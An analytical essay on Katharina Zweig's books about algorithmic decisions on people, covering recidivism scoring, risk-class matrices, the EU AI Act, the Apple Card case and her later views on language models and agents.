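Rare outcomes cause a further problem. In May 2019 Zweig discussed an American system for identifying terrorists that supposedly had a false-positive rate of only 0.008 percent. Among 55 million people, that rate would produce 4,400 innocent suspects. Zweig put the number of real targets at a few hundred. Even if the system found 1,000 real targets, more than four out of five people on its list would be innocent.

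Her first social reason concerns which errors are worse. In its handout for the German parliament's commission, the Algorithm Accountability Lab contrasts the jurist William Blackstone, who would rather let ten criminals go than see one innocent person in prison, with the former US vice-president Dick Cheney, who tended toward the opposite view. The two would draw very different lines on Zweig's hormone chart. Zweig writes in the preface that society should leave important decisions to machines only if it can trust them to follow its cultural and moral standards.

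This argument supports public control over a system's goals. It doesn't show that a human must decide every case, since a parliament could settle the balance between the two errors once and have the software apply it. The case for having a human decide each time rests more on scale and on what the data leave out. Zweig thinks AI in the hands of the state often has a higher potential for harm. A formula that is too harsh can affect every defendant in the country, not just those in one judge's courtroom. A judge can also respond to something nobody thought to put in a questionnaire.

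Zweig is also suspicious of people's reasons for wanting such machines. In *Entseelte Entscheidungen* ("soulless decisions"), Zweig (2018) asked her audience which unspoken images of humanity lead us to let software decide about people. She answers in the preface that we have come to see humans as irrational, manipulable and biased, although we always find other people much more irrational than ourselves.

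### Are human judges any better?

An obvious reply is that humans are biased and inconsistent, but the best-known evidence for this is disputed. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that judges granted about 65 percent of prisoners' parole requests just after a break and almost none just before the next one. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon objected that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Zweig (2018) presented the 2011 study to a working group on technology in the justice system in *HAL übernehmen Sie!*, and was rightly cautious in saying that studies like this *seem* to prove human irrationality.

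A 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City is harder to answer. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using an algorithm could have cut the number of defendants jailed by about 42 percent without increasing misconduct before trial, which mostly meant missed court dates. They could partly make up for the missing feedback because lenient judges had released many defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, and the records show how those defendants behaved. The result comes from a simulation, but it is good evidence that Zweig's technical reasons don't apply equally everywhere. They are weak when the outcome is easy to measure and soon known, as with a court date, but remain strong for hiring, where "a good employee" is hard to define and employers don't see how rejected applicants would have done.

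Human bias can also get into the software, as it did with Amazon's recruiting tool. Oehmer (2019) raises the same problem in response to the hope that algorithmic court rulings would be free of prejudice. The New York algorithm avoided part of this problem by learning from defendants' behavior rather than judges' decisions.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that human flaws don't mean machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve emotion, morality and value judgments that algorithms can't yet handle. This is closest to Zweig's social argument, and the New York result doesn't affect it. Their argument is weaker for bail, where the judge mainly makes a forecast, than for sentencing, where the judge also has to decide what someone deserves.

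An official's signature is not enough to keep a human in charge, because officials have reasons to follow the software. Zweig's slides on the Austrian employment service's software list some rules meant to keep staff in charge. Staff had to discuss the classification with the unemployed person and could move people up a group, and the software was only allowed to support the decision. Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, also calls for human oversight, as the machine's "conscience", in addition to prohibiting some high-risk machine judgments and regulating the others by risk.

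### Strong AI

Chapter 11 of the English edition is called "It's Time for 'The Talk' about Strong AI". Strong AI means a machine with general intelligence like a human's. Zweig's talks and handouts from 2018 and 2019 indicate how much weight she gave the subject at the time, but not what the chapter argues. The Algorithm Accountability Lab's slides from July 2019 list weak and strong AI among the terms that need defining. Neither the handout for parliament nor the May 2019 talk contains a forecast about strong AI.

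Both describe two public fears about AI, which rhyme in German as *sie wird dichten* (it will write poetry) and *sie wird richten* (it will judge). The fear about poetry is that AI will replace us even in the most human activities. Zweig spent nearly all her time on the fear about judging, which doesn't depend on strong AI. COMPAS, for example, could affect a defendant's freedom using a questionnaire and a formula.

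### The Algoscope and language models

General-purpose language models make the two fears harder to separate, since the same model can write a poem and rank job applicants. In 2019 Zweig placed software that only translates or recognises images mostly outside the Algoscope, unless it was part of something like a self-driving car. Translation was already a doubtful example, because if an official relies on it in an asylum interview, a mistake can lead to someone being denied protection.

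The principle behind the example has lasted better. A language model, like a recommendation system, has no single place in the matrix, because the supervision it needs depends on its use. Using one to describe jackets for a shop requires little supervision, but using the same model to rank job applicants requires a lot.

But the Algoscope depends on somebody knowing what the system is for. Zweig's readers are supposed to object when their employer introduces a decision system. If a recruiter pastes twenty applications into a chatbot and asks for the best three, the firm has begun using such a system without buying one, and the works council has nothing to object to. A fault in a popular model can also turn up in thousands of firms at once, so assessing each use separately will underestimate the total harm. Class 3 is also a problem because language models are neural networks, and a strict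 reading of the 2019 rules would keep them out of every use in that class.

### German and European rules

The German federal government's Data Ethics Commission published its own scheme, also with five levels, in October 2019, the month the book came out. The commission wanted no special measures at the lowest level, disclosure and later checks at the second, advance approval at the third, constant supervision through a live interface at the fourth, and a full or partial ban at the fifth. Advance approval is the clearest difference from Krafft and Zweig's scheme, which relies on disclosure and continuing inspection.

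The commission drew its levels as a pyramid with a single scale of potential harm. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen* traces this idea of "criticality", the danger a system poses in a specific context, through several earlier schemes to the EU's proposal for regulating AI. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* favors a matrix, because decision systems come in too many forms and settings for one scale. Krafft, Zweig and König, in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, later justified their matrix from the standpoint of the people the systems assess. The second axis matters in practice because two systems that can do equal harm may need different controls if only one allows an appeal to a human.

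The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly works with lists of uses. It agrees with Krafft and Zweig on many of their examples:

| Use | Krafft and Zweig | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised clothing adverts | Class 0 | No special duties |
| Targeted job adverts | Class 2 | High-risk |
| Election adverts | Class 3 | High-risk if meant to influence votes |
| Citizen score | Highest risk | Ban on social scoring |

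Sorting applicants and scoring people's credit are also high-risk. The Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but it classifies other software for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk. A tool like COMPAS, which also uses a person's criminal record, would therefore probably be legal under strict conditions. Zweig's second axis appears in the criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list, which include whether people can opt out and whether a result is easy to correct.

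The Act is milder than class 3 in that it lets providers of high-risk systems use neural networks, though they must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. It also exempts military and national security uses, so it doesn't cover the autonomous weapons on Zweig's 2019 chart. But it fills a gap in the Algoscope by putting duties on the makers of general-purpose models, whatever customers do with those models. These makers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

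The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027. On that timetable, an applicant rejected by hiring software in December 2026 will still have to rely mainly on data protection and anti-discrimination law.

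## How was the book received, and what has Zweig argued since?

The German edition, published in 2019, sold well. In the author note to Zweig's *Die KI war's!* (2023), Heyne calls it a *Spiegel* bestseller, a reference to the weekly magazine's sales charts, but doesn't give its position on the list. The book has also reached at least a sixth printing, which suggests that it kept selling, though print runs vary too much to estimate the number of copies.

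The English publisher opens its blurb for *Awkward Intelligence* with the phrase "international bestseller" but lists no countries or sales figures. A book that did well in Germany and then came out abroad could get that label without selling many copies in English.

Independent reviews of either edition are hard to find. The Canadian website TeachOnline lists the English edition under the heading "Book Review", but most of the text is the publisher's blurb. The unnamed writer adds that universities use AI to admit students based on how likely they are to stay and finish, and calls the book "a fun read with some real insights and challenges". Zweig's preface mentions a related example, software that judges whether someone is fit for a degree.

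Less fortunately, TeachOnline's version of the blurb describes AI in general as often "no better than simple guesswork", a phrase the publisher had applied only to predicting reoffending. Zweig can't have meant that, since she praises AI in the same preface for searching the web and winning at Go.

### The two titles

Zweig said in January 2026 that her publisher had suggested the German title. *Taktgefühl* means tact, a sense of what to say to whom and when to say nothing. It can also mean a sense of rhythm, and *Takt* is the German word for a processor's clock, so the title is a pun, whether or not it was intended.

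The title suits KAI, a cartoon robot who applies in the preface for the job of accompanying the reader. KAI can do a lot but is slow to understand people. Zweig brought him back in 2025 and imagined an employer's reference for him with the line "Er war stets bemüht" ("he always made an effort"), which in the coded language of German references means he was no good.

MIT Press kept the subtitle almost word for word but changed the title to *Awkward Intelligence*, which has the same initials as artificial intelligence. The German title means "An algorithm has no tact" and leaves open whether the algorithm is intelligent, whereas the English title implies that it is intelligent but clumsy. Neither title fits the COMPAS chapter very well, since the problem there is wrong predictions more than a lack of tact. The English title is also hard to reconcile with Zweig's later statement that machines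 have no intelligence at all.

### A right to reasons

*Die KI war's!* ("It was the AI!") begins with an oral exam. Computer science students who fail their last permitted resit can no longer study the subject at any German university. One examinee fell to their knees in front of Zweig and cried that they were going to die. She had to be able to justify the mark to the student and to her colleagues, and she thinks people have the same right to reasons when software is used to judge them.

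The second book repeats much of the first, including the ABC of computer science. Zweig still doesn't believe that success at translation or shopping recommendations means computers can judge people in more complex situations. But while writing the book, she was advising two companies and a career platform on using such systems in personnel work, and she has co-founded a consultancy, Trusted AI.

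The weight she puts on explanations is new. She argues that if neither the people who use a system nor the people it assesses can get a satisfactory explanation, they should question the use of the system and not just the single decision. She adds that understanding the process matters more when a wrong result is harder to recognise. If software wrongly detects a tumour in a scan, a biopsy can expose the mistake even if nobody knows how the software made it. There is no comparable test for an essay mark, so the student needs to know how it was reached. The third part of the book covers cases of this kind, such as marks, blocked accounts and terrorism suspects, and includes a chapter on whether value judgments can ever be automated.

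The 2023 rule goes further than the risk matrix, which allowed a job portal to use an opaque method under certain conditions. Under the rule, the portal's users could object to the whole system if nobody could explain why it had passed them over.

The rule is demanding, because people also make up reasons after the fact. Zweig seems aware of this, since she asks in a chapter title of her 2025 book whether human explanations are so much more believable. Still, people can be held to the reasons they give. If an examiner says that a student failed for being unable to explain recursion, a colleague who sat in can contradict him, and the next student who can't explain it should fail too.

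### The Apple Card

The main case in the first part of *Die KI war's!* shows what happens when nobody explains a decision. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson and his wife Jamie each applied for Apple's credit card. By Zweig's account, his limit was about 1,000 dollars and hers was about 50. He called the algorithm sexist on Twitter, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his wife's limit was a tenth of his, although they shared all their assets.

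Some readers asked whether Jamie Heinemeier Hansson simply had worse credit. The question made her husband furious, but Zweig likes it. She reasons that software gives the same result for the same data, so something in the couple's data must have differed. They paid for access to their credit scores and found that hers was higher, so the scores didn't explain the result. Zweig complains that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, didn't just show them the data it had used. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. If so, the couple had drawn the wrong conclusion, but from the best information they had.

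Zweig's reasoning about equal data works for a fixed scoring formula but not for chatbots, which usually generate their words partly at random. A recruiter who pastes the same applications into a chatbot twice may get two different rankings, which no difference in the data can explain.

Other readers said that Heinemeier Hansson should blame the bank, not Apple. Zweig answers that customers will always hold the user of an algorithm responsible first, whoever developed it. That is more practical than the long chain of responsibility, which leaves an angry customer with nobody in particular to complain to. But it doesn't quite settle her own example, because Goldman Sachs set the limits and Apple put its name on the card, so each could say that the other was the user.

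Zweig also uses the case to introduce a distinction from American law that would have helped the 2019 book. *Disparate treatment* means treating people worse on purpose because of a protected characteristic such as sex. *Disparate impact* means that a rule leaves one group worse off, whether or not anyone intended it. Zweig borrows an example from a handbook on the subject, in which a school sends every latecomer to the head teacher, so latecomers miss even more lessons. Asian American pupils are late most often because they live further away and even the earliest bus often arrives after the bell. The school has to change the rule or the bus service even though nobody meant to harm them.

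Zweig would first establish that a disadvantage exists, then fix it, and ask about intentions later. This is sensible for software, which has no intentions to examine. But the idea is less foreign to Germany than she makes it sound. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act has covered indirect discrimination since 2006, and a neutral-looking rule can violate it without any intent to discriminate.

### A tilde for chatbots

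Scoring formulas were still Zweig's main subject in 2023, but by 2025 she had turned to language models. *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* ("Does AI know that it knows nothing?"; Zweig, 2025) starts from a thank-you letter that she and her daughter had ChatGPT write over the Christmas holidays of 2022. The letter was good, except that it addressed the girl's godmother with the formal *Sie*. Zweig asked for the familiar *du*, which meant finding every pronoun and changing the verbs to match. ChatGPT did this without a mistake. If a person had done the same, she would have said that they had understood her.

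Zweig describes two camps in the debate over whether language models think. One regards the models as parrots that repeat which words people use in which context. The other, which she thinks is much larger among experts, sees the first signs of thinking. Zweig takes a position between the two. She writes that the models can't fully summarise, compare, understand or judge in the human sense, but that they can do parts of all these things. She proposes marking these partial abilities with a tilde, the sign scientists use for "approximately", so that a computer ~understands a request and ~summarises a text.

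The tilde is a useful reminder, but it doesn't show which part is missing. A summary that leaves out the main point and one that no reader could improve would both be ~summaries. Someone deciding whether to rely on the machine needs to know how often it produces each kind, which only testing can establish.

The publisher's description, which appears in Schweitzer Online's *Warum wir ChatGPT und Co. nicht unsere Kreditkarten überlassen sollten*, is blunter than the book. According to it, the models can't summarise, compare or analyse in the human sense, "even if it often looks that way". It omits Zweig's concession that they can do parts of these things.

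Zweig calls a chatbot's inventions "confabulation", which is a better word than "hallucination". Following a group of psychologists, she points out that a hallucination is a disorder of perception, while patients who confabulate sincerely make things up. In her examples, ChatGPT called the journalist Hilmar Schmundt Hitler's right-hand man, having mixed him up with his uncle. It said the Australian politician Brian Hood had been sentenced to prison for corruption that he had in fact exposed. It also gave an American lawyer court cases that didn't exist, which cost his firm 5,000 dollars. Zweig notes that these errors came from an old version, and she was impressed by a video of GPT-4o, itself an old model by late 2026, helping a blind man hail an available taxi.

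The book's most practical advice is never to give your credit card to an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent asked to arrange a trip to Iceland, for example, works out what the trip requires and then makes the bookings one by one. Zweig argues that readers could trust an agent only if it could understand them and think about what they had asked for.

That condition is too strong. People trust a navigation program that understands nothing about their journey, because it has a good record and a wrong turn does little harm. The risk matrix provides a better argument for caution. An agent with free use of a credit card can do a lot of damage before its owner notices, and a non-refundable flight to the wrong city is hard to undo. The case for "never" is weaker if the agent has to ask before every payment or can only use a card with 50 euros on it, because it can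 then do less harm.

### Do machines have any intelligence?

Zweig goes further in the SAATKORN podcast *How Dangerous Is AI in Recruiting*. The host quotes her as saying, in German, that we read intelligence into the machine although it has none. In her book, she had granted that language models have "parts" of intelligence.

Current systems make the sentence hard to defend if intelligence means the ability to solve difficult problems. Koch (2026), in *Kooperieren mit KI-Agenten*, a set of slides from July, quotes the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that people constantly have to raise their estimate of language models' mathematical abilities, and that he had just raised his own considerably after using ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Koch also cites a news report that AI's abilities in cyberattack and defence were doubling every four months and that the British government's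 tests were reaching their limits. The models have improved again since then.

Zweig's 2025 book contains the best argument against her. She likes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's description of AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if a person did them. Research mathematics is surely one of those things. She also observes that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it, as happened with calculators and chess computers. Her claim that "it has none" could easily be another example.

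She may mean something else by intelligence, such as grasping what words refer to or being conscious. If so, a machine doing good mathematics wouldn't directly refute her. But her sentence would then be little help to an employer, because a machine without that kind of intelligence might still do the work well.

Her claim about judging people doesn't depend on the sentence about intelligence. SAATKORN reports her view that hiring decisions are value judgments. The host's English summary says these are the decisions machines are "worst at", while the German one says only that machines are suited to them to a very limited extent. The milder German version is easier to defend. A mathematician can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it, but two managers can agree on every fact in an application and still disagree about whether the applicant would make a good colleague. A cleverer machine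 doesn't settle that disagreement, because somebody still has to decide what the firm wants.

The two summaries also differ on her forecast for the industry. In the English one, she is convinced that the hype about language models will collapse; according to the German one, it might not last. Either way, she worries that a crash would hurt kinds of AI that are more useful. Even if she is right, a crash would show that prices and promises had been too high, but it wouldn't change what the models can do.

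Better models weaken one part of Zweig's case against letting machines judge people. Unlike a scoring formula, a language model can read a cover letter in which an applicant explains that she spent three years caring for her father. It can also write a polite and plausible reason for rejecting her, but she would have no way to tell whether that reason had anything to do with her place in the ranking.
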